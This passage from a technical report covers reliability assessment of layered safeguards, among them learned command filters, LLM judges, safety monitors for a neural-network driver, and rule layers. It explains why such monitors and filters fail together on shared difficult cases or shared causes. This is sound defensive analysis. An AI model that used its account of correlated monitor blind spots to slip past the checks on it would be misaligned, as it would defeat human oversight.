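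Finally, someone or something has to recognise every failure, which is difficult in operation because other safeguards hide failures. If the filter misses a hazardous command and the operator lowers the pressure in time, the log may show only a routine alarm. Ladkin and Littlewood require the analyst to find and count these masked failures too.

The difficulty in testing is knowing the right answer. For a reactor, a physical simulation may provide it, but to determine whether a text is dangerous, developers often use an *LLM judge*, a large language model that decides whether an input, output or action is allowed. If the judge detects only 80% of failures, regardless of their type, a clean run of 300 demands supports a PFD of 0.0125 instead of 0.01. This increase is modest, but it could be far larger if the judge resembles the filter and tends to miss the same hazards. If the judge misses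 every hazard that the filter misses, the filter will pass any test scored by that judge.

### Using the neighbourhood of each test input

A simple test tries each chosen input once, so it provides no information about nearby inputs. This matters for learned classifiers because a tiny change to an input they classify correctly can reverse their answer. Researchers call the altered input an *adversarial example*. A classifier is *locally robust* around an input if no change below a certain size reverses its answer.

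Dong and colleagues base their estimate of a classifier's misclassification probability on local robustness as well as the demand profile, which they call the operational profile. In outline, the method has four steps:

1. Divide the possible inputs into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct answer.
2. Estimate how often operation will produce an input from each cell.
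3. Estimate what proportion of the inputs in each cell the classifier gets wrong.
4. Multiply the two numbers for each cell and add up the results.

With $Q_i$ for the probability of cell $i$ and $u_i$ for the proportion of wrong answers in it, the probability of misclassifying a random input is

$$\sum_i Q_i\,u_i$$

With the profile restricted to hazardous commands, this is the earlier formula for a PFD, with cells in place of single inputs.

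Much research on robustness is only about whether an adversarial example exists near a given input. Dong and colleagues instead measure the proportion of nearby inputs that are adversarial. They argue that a classifier will rarely withstand every possible change to its input, and that every application can accept some level of risk. They divide the inputs into cells, which also reduces the work of judging failures because one known answer is used for a whole cell.

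This assumption may not hold near physical limits. If a command is safe at 180 degrees and hazardous at 181, a cell that contains both has no single correct answer, and a filter's most difficult cases may well lie along such boundaries. The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of input variables, so for images or text an analyst can examine only a sample, which brings back the statistical uncertainty of the simpler test. The method also needs a demand profile, so it is still vulnerable to distribution shift.

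Dong and colleagues propose using existing regulatory principles to set the system-level target, which they pass down to the components through a fault tree. For example, a system with learned components could be required to be at least as safe as one without them, or as a human doing the job.

Suppose the example plant's owner allows 0.00001 accidents a year in Scenario A. An accident there requires a hazardous command and the failure of the filter, the alarm response and the trip, so the filter can have a PFD of up to 0.00001 / (1 × 0.1 × 0.01) = 0.01. The filter fails if its computer is down or if it misjudges the command. If the owner allows 0.005 for downtime, about 0.005 remains for misjudgements, which 600 clean demands would support. Without the operator and the trip, the filter would need a PFD of 0.00001, and testing it would take 300,000 clean demands even with no allowance for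 downtime. The other safeguards make the filter's target practical to test, as long as they do not tend to fail when the filter does.

### What happens when the controller is retrained

A safeguard's demands usually come from another part of the system, and changing that part can alter the PFD even if the safeguard stays the same. This undermines a plan for assessing a learned controller and its monitor separately. Engineers would measure how often the controller creates a hazardous situation, measure what share of these situations the monitor fails to resolve, and multiply the two. This would take far less testing than waiting for accidents in the complete system. Engineers could also avoid retesting the monitor after each controller update, but only if the updates didn't change the monitor's PFD.

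Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tried this with a simulated car. A neural network drove the car, and a monitor with its own laser sensor applied the brakes when it detected an imminent collision. The monitor used fixed rules and stayed the same throughout. The researchers saved the network at five stages of training and ran each version on the same 2,400 trips, which varied in route and traffic. They first ran each trip without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived. Then they replayed each trip with the monitor, allowing it to brake only in the last two seconds before a crash, and recorded whether it prevented the crash.

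They use the word "coverage" for the share of crashes that the monitor prevented, which corresponds to 1 minus the PFD. The two best versions of the controller compare as follows:

| Traffic | Measure | Earlier version | Later version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Normal | PFD of the monitor | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Normal | Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 |
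| Twice as many vehicles | Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Twice as many vehicles | PFD of the monitor | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.173 | 0.204 |

With twice as many vehicles, the later version caused 26% fewer crashes by itself but 18% more with the monitor. Further training had taught the controller to avoid many situations that the monitor would have resolved anyway, so a larger share of the remaining situations were ones the monitor could not resolve. Averaged over all four traffic conditions, the later version with the monitor had 0.174 crashes per kilometre. An analyst who used the monitor's old PFD would have estimated 0.107, which is 39% too low.

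Terrosi and colleagues offer these figures only to show that the effect can happen. Their car still crashed every few kilometres, and all five versions came from a single course of training. The monitor's PFD also did not rise steadily, since it fell between the third and fourth versions in two of the four traffic conditions. The results don't show how common the effect is in mature systems, but they do mean that an assessor cannot assume a monitor's PFD still holds after an update to the controller.

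The same thing could happen in the example plant. The controller issues an average of one hazardous command a year, with 0.9 concerning heat and 0.1 concerning the feed. The filter stops all the heat commands but misses a tenth of the feed commands, or 0.01 a year. Suppose that retraining the controller cuts the hazardous heat commands to 0.1 a year and leaves the feed commands unchanged. The controller now issues 0.2 hazardous commands a year, 80% fewer than before, but the filter still misses 0.01 a year, so the accident frequency in Scenario A does not fall. The filter's PFD has risen from 0.01 to 0.05, and an analyst who kept the old value would estimate the accident frequency at a fifth of the correct figure.

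Terrosi and colleagues conclude that every change to the learned part calls for a new quantitative assessment of the whole system. They also ask whether training the controller on the monitor's alerts would make things worse. Their experiment did not test this, but it seems plausible because such training would remove the errors that the monitor can detect.

### Whether software should have a failure probability at all

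Many engineers distrust any number for software reliability. DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, assigns software a level from A to E according to how serious the effects of a failure would be, and sets stricter development and verification requirements for the more serious levels. It states that developing software to a given level does not imply a failure rate, and that a safety assessment cannot use the levels as it uses hardware failure rates. Hardware failure rates come from observing parts that break, whereas a software level reflects how rigorously the program was developed and verified. Nobody has established what failure rate results from a given degree of rigor.

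The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes IEC 61508, allows roughly the inference that the aviation standard forbids. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of Part 1 for the third edition, states that the probability of systematic failures, which come from mistakes in design, "cannot in general be quantified". Yet if a system meets all the requirements of the standard, its makers may claim that it achieves the target PFD. Ladkin and Littlewood find this odd. They argue that if a safety function has to reach a certain reliability, so does the software inside it, and someone should demonstrate that it does. They think such demonstrations should be routine, but they know of very few.

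DO-178C's warning is compatible with the case for statistical testing. The warning concerns numbers that people infer from a development process, while Ladkin and Littlewood want numbers from observed demands. But they think statistical evidence alone is rarely enough, and they see serious obstacles to relying on it for SIL 2 and above. Knowledge of a program's inner workings is rarely enough on its own either, so an assessor needs both.

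Littlewood and Strigini set out the main limit in 1993. If an assessor's only evidence is $n$ demands without a failure, and the assessor started with no opinion about the PFD, the chance that the next $n$ demands will also be failure-free is only about one half (exactly $(n+1)/(2n+1)$ with a uniform prior distribution for the PFD). Testing can therefore support a claim of reliability only over roughly as many demands as someone has tested. For the strictest target in the IEC draft, one dangerous failure in a billion hours of continuous operation, the test-size rule would require three billion hours without a dangerous failure, or about 340,000 years.

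A learned filter with a target of 0.01 is far from that extreme, and most owners can run 300 good test demands. The argument from careful development is weaker for a learned filter than for ordinary software. As Terrosi and colleagues note, a neural network has no explicit design that engineers derived from a specification, so they cannot check the design against the specification step by step. An assessor of conventional software may also have grounds to believe that a simple program contains no faults, which makes a test without failures more persuasive, but hardly anyone would believe that of a trained classifier. The case for measuring a PFD is therefore stronger for learned safeguards than for the software that started the dispute, even though the conditions for measuring it are harder to meet.

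### Learned components in the functional safety standards

International standards are only beginning to cover learned components. The first document was ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report (TR 5469) from IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that provides information but sets no requirements. It describes risk factors and available methods for three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and as a tool for designing safety functions. The example plant has the first two, since the filter is a learned safety function and the trip protects a reactor controlled by an optimising program.

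Its successor, TS 22440, will set requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, Part 1 covers the same three uses and is meant to be used with existing functional safety standards. It was still a new project in May 2024. ISO/IEC records show that Part 3, which contains examples of application, had reached committee draft by 2026 and that the comment period ended on 11 April.

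The third edition of IEC 61508 relies on this specification. It divides AI software into three technology classes from TR 5469. Roughly, existing safety standards are sufficient for class I, class II needs additional methods that engineers can identify, and class III has no sufficient set of methods yet known. The 2025 draft of Part 1 applies on its own to class I, but applies to class II only in combination with TS 22440. Its only provision for class III is that safety integrity levels can apply to the hardware that runs the software. A neural network that filters commands would probably fall into class II at best.

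As of early October 2026, the third edition, which will replace the 2010 edition, is not yet in force. The final vote on Part 1 closes on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and the vote on the software requirements in Part 3 closes the same day, according to IEC's schedule. The new edition adds little on AI beyond clarifying the scope, and otherwise refers readers to external guidance.

Part 7, which is also in its final vote, may affect test results more directly. IEC (2026) lists new wording, explanations and examples for Part 7's Annex D, which covers software that is "proven in use". Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their paper because they found the 2010 version of that annex sparse and sometimes misleading about when a clean operating record justifies a claim of reliability.

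## How difficult cases defeat several safeguards at once

With the filter in place, the only hazardous commands that reach the operator and the trip are those the filter has missed. The trip's PFD of 0.01 is an average over all hazardous commands, but the missed ones may be harder than average for the trip to handle. For example, a command that raises the pressure very fast might differ from the filter's training examples and also leave the trip too little time to act.

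For two safeguards on the same demand, the exact rule is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1 \times p_{2|1}$$

Here $p_1$ is the PFD of the first safeguard, and $p_{2|1}$ is the *conditional failure probability* of the second, the share of demands missed by the first that the second also misses. The product of the two PFDs, $p_1p_2$, gives the probability that both fail only if the failures are independent, so that $p_{2|1}$ equals $p_2$. A third safeguard adds a factor $p_{3|12}$, its failure probability on the demands that both others have missed. An analyst would write these probabilities on the branches of an event tree.

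If the trip fails on 10% of the commands that the filter misses, the joint failure probability is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, ten times the product of the PFDs. Testing the trip by itself would not reveal this, because the filter misses only 1% of hazardous commands. The trip could fail on 10% of those and 0.9% of the rest and still have a PFD of 0.01.

To measure the conditional failure probability, the owner must collect hazardous commands that the filter misses and test the trip on them. Collecting 300 such misses takes about 30,000 hazardous commands, which is feasible only in a simulator. Without such evidence, the only certain upper bound on the joint failure probability is the smaller of the two PFDs, which gives no credit for the other safeguard.

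### Correlation between failures

Dependence can also be expressed as a correlation. Score each safeguard 1 on a demand where it fails and 0 where it works, and let ρ be the correlation between the two scores. Then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

When the PFDs are small, the square root is far larger than $p_1p_2$, so even a small correlation can account for most of the result. The table shows this for two equally reliable safeguards with a correlation of 0.1.

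| PFD of each safeguard | Product of the PFDs | Joint probability with ρ = 0.1 | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.019 | 1.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00109 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000101 | 101 |

If the filter and the trip had this correlation and the operator's failures stayed independent, Scenario A would cause 0.00011 accidents a year instead of 0.00001.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) applies the identity to safeguards around large language models and points out two limits. First, the identity holds when both safeguards judge the same input, but safeguards often work in sequence, and one that rewrites the input changes what the next one receives. Second, ρ can reach 1 only if the two PFDs are equal. With PFDs of 0.01 for the filter and 0.1 for the operator, ρ is only 0.30 even if the operator fails every time the filter does. The conditional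 probability that the operator fails, given that the filter has failed, would be 1, which is much easier to interpret.

A second safeguard can still help when its failures are positively correlated with those of the first. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that it lowers the failure probability by $p_1(1-p_{2|1})$, which is more than zero as long as it stops anything that the first one misses.

### Why separately built safeguards fail together

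The main theory of such dependence comes from *N-version programming*, a technique from the 1970s. Several teams write the same program without communicating, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. Its supporters expected the teams to make unrelated mistakes, so that the versions would fail independently.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this does not follow even if the teams have no influence on each other at all. In their model, each demand $x$ has a *difficulty* θ(x), the probability that a program drawn at random from all those that could have been written for the task fails on it. Two teams working separately amount to two random draws, so both programs fail on demand $x$ with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the demand profile gives

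$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

E[θ] is the average PFD of a single program, so $(E[\theta])^2$ would be the probability that both programs fail if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between demands. It is never negative, and it is zero only if all demands that can occur are equally difficult. The joint probability is therefore at least $(E[\theta])^2$, and in any realistic task it is higher.

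Suppose two separately built filters check the same commands. On 90% of hazardous commands, each fails with probability 0.001, and on the other 10%, each fails with probability 0.1.

- The PFD of each filter is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109.
- The product of the PFDs is 0.0109² = 0.00012.
- The true joint probability is 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.0010, or 8.4 times the product.
- The second filter fails on 0.0010 / 0.0109, or about 9%, of the commands that the first one misses.

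The difficult commands make up 10% of all hazardous commands but 92% of those the first filter misses. The second filter therefore works almost entirely on difficult commands, and it misses one in ten of them. The correlation between the two filters' failures in this example is only 0.08.

A third filter of the same kind would also fail on about a tenth of what the first two miss. Each extra filter therefore cuts the remaining failures by a factor of about ten, although its PFD suggests a factor of 92. Halving both filters' failure rate on the difficult commands would cut the probability that both fail to a quarter, while making them perfect on the easy commands would barely change it. An average PFD does not show which kind of improvement a developer has made.

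The effect can be far stronger. In a contrived example from Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), 99% of demands never cause a failure and the rest have difficulties between 0.1 and 0.7. A single program's PFD is 0.0058, and two programs fail together with probability 0.0037, about 110 times the product of their PFDs.

The model also applies to hardware. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* builds on an earlier hardware model in which components fail more often in some operating environments than in others. A harsh environment has the same role as a difficult demand, and redundant components again fail together more often than the product of their failure probabilities would suggest.

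Two features of the model limit how an assessor can use it. First, θ is an average over programs that nobody has written, so estimating it for a given demand would take many separately developed versions. This is easier for a learned filter, because its owner can train fifty copies from different random starting points and count how many miss each test command. But the copies would share their training data, so they would probably resemble each other more than filters from separate suppliers would. Second, the formula gives the average over all possible pairs, so any particular pair may do much better or worse.

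### Different methods, different difficult cases

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both programs come from the same population, so that whatever is difficult for one is equally difficult for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, drop this assumption. If one team works by method A and another by method B, each method has its own difficulty function, and

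$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the demands that are difficult for A tend to be easy for B, and the pair then fails together less often than independent safeguards would.

In the example, even a small overlap between the commands that the two filters find difficult is enough to weaken their combined protection. Each filter still finds 10% of hazardous commands difficult, but the two sets of commands can now differ.

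| Share of commands difficult for both filters | Joint failure probability | Ratio to the product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% (complete overlap) | 0.0010 | 8.4 |
| 5% | 0.00051 | 4.3 |
| 1% | 0.00012 | 1 |
| 0% | 0.000021 | 0.18 |

If the two filters share half their difficult commands, the probability that both fail is still more than four times the product of their PFDs. To justify multiplying the PFDs, the developers would have to show that no more than 1% of commands are difficult for both filters, a tenth of the share that is difficult for each one.

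Littlewood and colleagues think it reasonable to expect any two methods to differ somewhat, and so treat Eckhardt and Lee's result as the pessimistic extreme. But they see no way to justify claiming negative covariance in a real application. The only example of it they cite comes from an experiment with deliberately inserted errors, which they call rather contrived.

Using different methods to develop two programs also does not guarantee a better pair. Method B may have quite different weaknesses from method A but be so unreliable that one program from each is worse than two from A. If the methods are equally good and either program can prevent the accident, as with a filter and a trip, mixing methods is on average at least as good as using one method for both. Under majority voting, where two of three versions must work, mixing methods can be worse than using one.

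The same covariance can arise between a safeguard and the system it checks. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) considers AI models that write software and others that check it for flaws. He proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on the writer's flaws by its miss rate on flaws from elsewhere. Suppose the filter at the example plant misses 5% of the hazardous commands that the controller issues and 1% of those that engineers compose. The ratio is then 5, and the PFD for Scenario A should be 0.05. Ghanem suspects that the ratio will exceed 1 for models with similar training, but he presents the general claim as an untested hypothesis.

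### The Knight and Leveson experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested directly whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version from the same specification. The program reads simulated radar reflections, checks fifteen conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each version because a shared set might have removed the faults they had in common.

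The researchers then ran all 27 versions on one million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six versions never failed, the average version failed on 0.07% of cases, and the worst failed on just under 1%.

Given each version's failure rate, at least two would be expected to fail on the same case about 127 times in a million if failures were independent. This happened 1,255 times. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, far more than the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level. In two cases, eight versions failed together.

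Pairs of versions differed widely in how often they failed together. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 cases, and version 20, from California, failed on 936. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.3, but version 20 failed on all 323 cases that version 8 failed on. Version 20's PFD was below 0.001, but its probability of failure given that version 8 had failed was 1, so it would have added nothing as a backup to version 8. Version 24 failed on 260 cases, but never together with any of the nine versions from Virginia.

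Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand afterwards. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. In other cases, programs failed together although their faults had no obvious connection in the code. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (Knight and Leveson) explains that this can happen when unrelated faults lie on the paths that different programs take for the same input. Comparing two safeguards' known faults is therefore a poor substitute for running both on the same demands. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) gives a fuller analysis of the faults.

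### The dispute and the gain from diversity

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had helped to develop N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the experiment. They blamed the result on a "casual programming process", inadequate testing, and a problem too small to allow much diversity. They also cited their own study, in which identical faults were rare, and conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the versions were accepted.

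Knight and Leveson answered that their versions had lower failure rates than any the Los Angeles group had published. They argued that counting identical faults was irrelevant because independence concerns failures on the same input, and the Los Angeles study had not tested for that. The study's 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which made the programs more alike.

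Knight and Leveson have the better case on the narrow question of independence. In a NASA experiment, teams at four universities wrote 20 versions of another program, using a method close to the one Knight and Leveson's critics recommended. Eckhardt and colleagues, who included one of those critics, collected the same kind of data from these versions in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to Knight and Leveson, Eckhardt's group also had to reject independence.

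Evidence that versions do not fail independently does not show how much diversity helps. Knight and Leveson's reply gives average failure rates for single versions and for groups of three that decide by majority vote. The fourth column below shows the failure rate for a group of three equally reliable versions if they failed independently, $3p^2 - 2p^3$, where $p$ is the failure rate of a single version.

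| Experiment | Single version | Three versions | Three versions if independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knight and Leveson, 27 versions | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | 0.0000015 |
| NASA, 20 versions | 0.006 | 0.0002 | 0.00011 |
| Kelly, 18 versions | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Voting reduced failures about 18-fold in Knight and Leveson's experiment and 30-fold in NASA's. Groups of three versions still failed more often than they would have if the versions had failed independently, about 27 times as often in Knight and Leveson's experiment and about twice as often in NASA's. Voting hardly helped in the experiment by John Kelly, one of the critics, but the versions were so unreliable that it would hardly have helped even if they had failed independently. His 100 test cases may also have been chosen because they were difficult.

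Littlewood and colleagues report that in every controlled experiment they know of, systems with several versions were on average more reliable than single versions, sometimes much more so. In an experiment with industrial programmers, a second version masked about 70% of the first one's failures, so the probability that the second failed when the first did was about 0.3. But some of Knight and Leveson's three-version groups were less reliable than some of their single versions. An average gain from published experiments is therefore a weak basis for estimating the PFD of a particular pair.

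The experiments also don't show whether the money for a second version would be better spent elsewhere, such as on testing the first. Language models are changing this tradeoff by making additional versions of a program cheap, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes people experimenting with the idea again. Ghanem cites two 2026 preprints that repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with AI coding agents and found substantial common failures.

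Testing the pair directly avoids assumptions about dependence, but it takes as long as testing one program to the same target. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliabilities required of life-critical software. A joint target of 0.0001 for a filter and its backup is still feasible to check with realistic tests in a simulator.

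### A safeguard that may have no faults

For one kind of pair, an assessor can multiply two probabilities without assuming that the safeguards fail independently. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) considers two safeguards, either of which can bring the system to a safe state. Safeguard A is an ordinary program that presumably contains faults. Safeguard B is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may contain none. Rushby, in *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, calls software "perfect" if it will never fail in operation, however long it is used. Perfection in this sense concerns only the claims that matter for safety, so the program need not match its specification in every detail.

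The argument is short. Both safeguards can fail on a demand only if A fails and B is imperfect. Whether B is imperfect was settled when its developers finished it, so it does not depend on which demand arrives next. For a given A, the two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

$$P(\text{both fail}) \le \mathrm{PFD}_A \times P(B \text{ is imperfect})$$

If A has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01 and B has a 10% chance of being imperfect, the probability that both fail on a demand is at most 0.001. This bound is cautious because it assumes that an imperfect B fails on every demand that A fails on. The bound still holds when some demands are difficult, because a perfect B handles those too.

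A *rule layer*, a safeguard made of fixed, hand-written rules with no trained model, may qualify as safeguard B. For example, a rule that blocks any command to open the feed valve beyond 60% has one input and one threshold. An engineer can check the rule for every possible command and have someone else prove that the code follows it. The main remaining risks are that 60% is the wrong limit or that everyone has overlooked something.

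A trained network can hardly qualify as the possibly perfect safeguard, because engineers cannot check it rule by rule. A filter with a measured PFD of 0.01 has already failed on some demands, so it is certainly imperfect. The second factor in the bound, the probability of imperfection, is then 1, and the bound for the pair is just the PFD of safeguard A. The network can still serve as safeguard A, which needs only an ordinary PFD.

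The rule layer must also cover the demands that the filter misses. In an earlier illustration, the filter blocked every hazardous heat command but missed a tenth of the hazardous feed commands. A perfect rule against excessive heating would add nothing, because the filter already blocks every command the rule covers. With a feed-valve rule that has a 10% chance of being imperfect, the probability that a hazardous command gets past both layers would fall from 0.01 to at most 0.001.

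The weak point is the probability of imperfection, which no feasible test can measure. An assessor has to judge it from the program's simplicity, the quality of the analysis and the record of similar programs. Some assessors may find it hard to believe that any program is perfect. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the reasoning to a "quasi-perfect" safeguard, whose PFD may be tiny instead of zero.

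The assessor's uncertainty can also reintroduce dependence. Suppose the same company built both safeguards, and the assessor thinks it equally likely that the company is careful or careless. If it is careful, A has a PFD of 0.002 and B has a 2% chance of being imperfect. If it is careless, these figures are 0.018 and 18%. The averages are 0.01 and 10%, whose product is 0.001, but the average of the two products is 0.00164. *Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) develops cautious estimates for assessors who are unsure of both numbers.

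The bound covers faults in B's design, but even a perfect program fails when its computer loses power. If the filter runs on the same computer, the power loss stops both B and the filter at once.

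## Shared causes and how they enter the calculation

A *common-cause failure* is the failure of several safeguards through one shared cause, such as a power loss that stops both a filter and its backup. Such a failure requires a cause and a *coupling factor* that lets the cause reach more than one component, according to *Quantitative Risk Analysis of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (Bao, Shorthill and colleagues, 2021). For example, heat can damage a computer, and if two computers share a cabinet, the same heat can damage both. The paper lists design, hardware, installation, maintenance, procedures and location among the common coupling factors.

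Learned safeguards have further coupling factors. Two filters trained on the same examples also learn the same labelling errors, and two filters built on one base model may miss the same inputs. A faulty update from a shared supplier or one wrong configuration file can disable both. A contractor who sets up isolated test environments for several AI developers could repeat one misconfiguration at all of them.

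Difficult demands also make safeguards fail together, but each safeguard then fails through its own error, and the next demand may be easy for both. A shared cause often persists until someone removes it, so the safeguards may fail together on one demand after another. Engineers can also find many shared causes by inspection before anything has failed and remove them, for example by installing a second power supply.

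The two kinds of dependence can overlap. For example, a gap in a shared training set is a shared cause that also makes certain commands difficult for both filters. An analyst can include the gap as either kind but should count it only once.

### One wrong limit in two safeguards

In the example plant, the filter and the trip both rely on the same pressure limit, an estimate of the highest pressure the reactor can safely withstand. Engineers labelled the filter's training commands as hazardous if they would push the pressure above this limit, and they set the trip to act just before the pressure reaches it. Suppose there is a probability of 0.001 that the limit is too high. If it is, the filter will approve commands that it should block, and the trip will act too late. For simplicity, assume that both then fail on every hazardous command.

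Both PFDs are still 0.01, and each now includes the 0.001 for the wrong limit. If the limit is right, each safeguard fails with probability (0.01 − 0.001) / 0.999, or about 0.009, and these remaining failures are independent. The joint failure probability is therefore

$$P(\text{both fail}) = 0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.009^2 \approx 0.00108$$

Multiplying the two PFDs would give 0.0001, which is too low by a factor of about 11. With one hazardous command a year and an operator who fails to respond to one alarm in ten, Scenario A causes 1 × 0.1 × 0.00108, or about 0.00011, accidents a year instead of 0.00001. The accident frequencies in the other scenarios do not change, because the filter does not protect the plant there and the trip's PFD of 0.01 already includes the wrong limit.

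Reducing the filter's own errors to a tenth, from 0.009 to 0.0009, would now lower the joint failure probability only from 0.00108 to 0.00101, and the accident frequency in Scenario A by about 7%. Even a filter that made no errors of its own would leave 0.0001 accidents a year. If the owner instead had another engineer check the pressure limit, and this halved the probability that the limit is wrong, the accident frequency in Scenario A would fall by almost half.

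The figure of 0.00011 is an average of two very different cases. If the limit is right, Scenario A causes an accident about once in 120,000 years. If it is wrong, only the operator can stop a hazardous command from causing an accident, and the expected rate is one accident every ten years. The owner has only one plant, so one of these two rates applies to it, and the owner does not know which.

If the limit is wrong, testing the filter may not reveal the error, because a simulator that uses the same limit will count the filter's wrong answers as correct. The analyst then has to add the probability of a wrong limit separately.

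The result also depends on the alarm, which the calculation treats as independent of the limit. If engineers had derived the alarm's threshold from the same wrong limit, the alarm might sound too late for the operator to act. All three safeguards would then fail together with a probability of at least 0.001, and Scenario A would cause about 0.001 accidents a year, as many as before the owner installed the filter.

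When engineers design several safeguards for the same worst case, an error in that case affects them all. An accident in September 2008 revealed such an error. An electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, released several tonnes of helium into its tunnel. Sakharov (2026) reports in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* that the flow of helium was substantially larger than the worst credible case in an earlier risk analysis. The accident led to a reassessment of that case and changes to the protective measures.

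### A shared component in a fault tree

A fault tree gives the right answer for the pressure limit without a special rule, as it did for the faulty pressure sensor in Scenario C. Let *L* stand for a wrong limit, *F* for the filter's own failure and *T* for the trip's own failure. Both safeguards fail if

(*L* OR *F*) AND (*L* OR *T*)

which is logically the same as

*L* OR (*F* AND *T*)

The failure occurs if the limit is wrong or if the two separate failures happen together. Engineers call each of these a *minimal cut set*, a set of events that produces the failure and includes no unnecessary events. Adding their probabilities gives 0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.00108.

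Multiplying the two PFDs goes wrong because it treats the limit as if it could be right for one safeguard and wrong for the other. Written out, the product is

$$(L+F)(L+T) = L^2 + LT + FL + FT$$

where the letters now stand for probabilities. The first term, *L*², is 0.000001, the probability that two unrelated limits are both wrong. There is only one limit, so the term should be *L*, or 0.001, which is a thousand times larger. The two middle terms should disappear, because they describe cases that *L* already covers.

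Protection systems often share hardware in this way. *Optimal SIL Allocation to the Safety Functions Implemented over Layers of Protection* (Alijagic, 2025) describes an oil and gas installation with two layers of protection against escaping gas. The first isolates the leaking equipment and switches off electrical devices that might ignite the gas. If that fails, the second releases the pressure in a controlled way and starts the firefighting systems. The same safety computer runs both layers, so a dangerous fault in it disables them both.

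If the shared computer has a PFD of 0.0001, the probability that both layers fail cannot be lower than 0.0001, however good the sensors and valves are. Suppose each layer has a PFD of 0.01, including the computer. Multiplying the two PFDs gives 0.0001, but the actual probability that both layers fail is 0.0001 + 0.0099², or about 0.0002. The computer doubles this probability even though it causes only one in a hundred of each layer's failures. Alijagic calls the neglect of such shared components a serious limitation of LOPA.

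### The beta factor

A fault tree includes only the shared causes that someone has identified. Bao and colleagues recommend modelling at least some of them as explicit events where possible, but the number of causes and coupling factors can quickly become unmanageable. For groups of identical components, analysts often account for the rest with a single number, the *beta factor* (β), which Fleming proposed in 1975. It is the fraction of a component's failures that also disable its redundant partners.

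Suppose a reactor has three identical pressure sensors, any one of which can trigger a shutdown. Each has a PFD of 0.01, and β is 0.05.

1. Multiply the PFD by β to get the probability that all three fail through a shared cause: 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005.
2. The rest of the PFD, 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095, is the probability that a given sensor fails by itself.
3. The shutdown fails if all three sensors fail, either together or separately: 0.0005 + 0.0095³ = 0.000501.

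For *m* identical components, each with a PFD of *Q*, the general formula is

$$P(\text{all fail}) \approx \beta Q + \bigl[(1-\beta)Q\bigr]^m$$

If the sensors failed independently, the result would be 0.000001, about 500 times lower. Because of the first term, adding more identical sensors soon stops helping. Two sensors give 0.00059, three give 0.000501 and four give 0.0005. Reducing the result much further requires a lower β, which the plant might achieve by using a different type of sensor in a different place.

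The wrong pressure limit fits the same formula with β = 0.1, since it causes a tenth of each safeguard's failures. But keeping that β after the owner improved the filter would understate the shared failures, because the model assumes they are a fixed fraction of all failures. Reducing the filter's own errors does not make the wrong limit less likely. With those errors cut to a tenth, the filter's PFD is about 0.0019, and the wrong limit causes more than half of its failures. An analyst who kept β at 0.1 would put the shared part at 0.00019 instead of 0.001.

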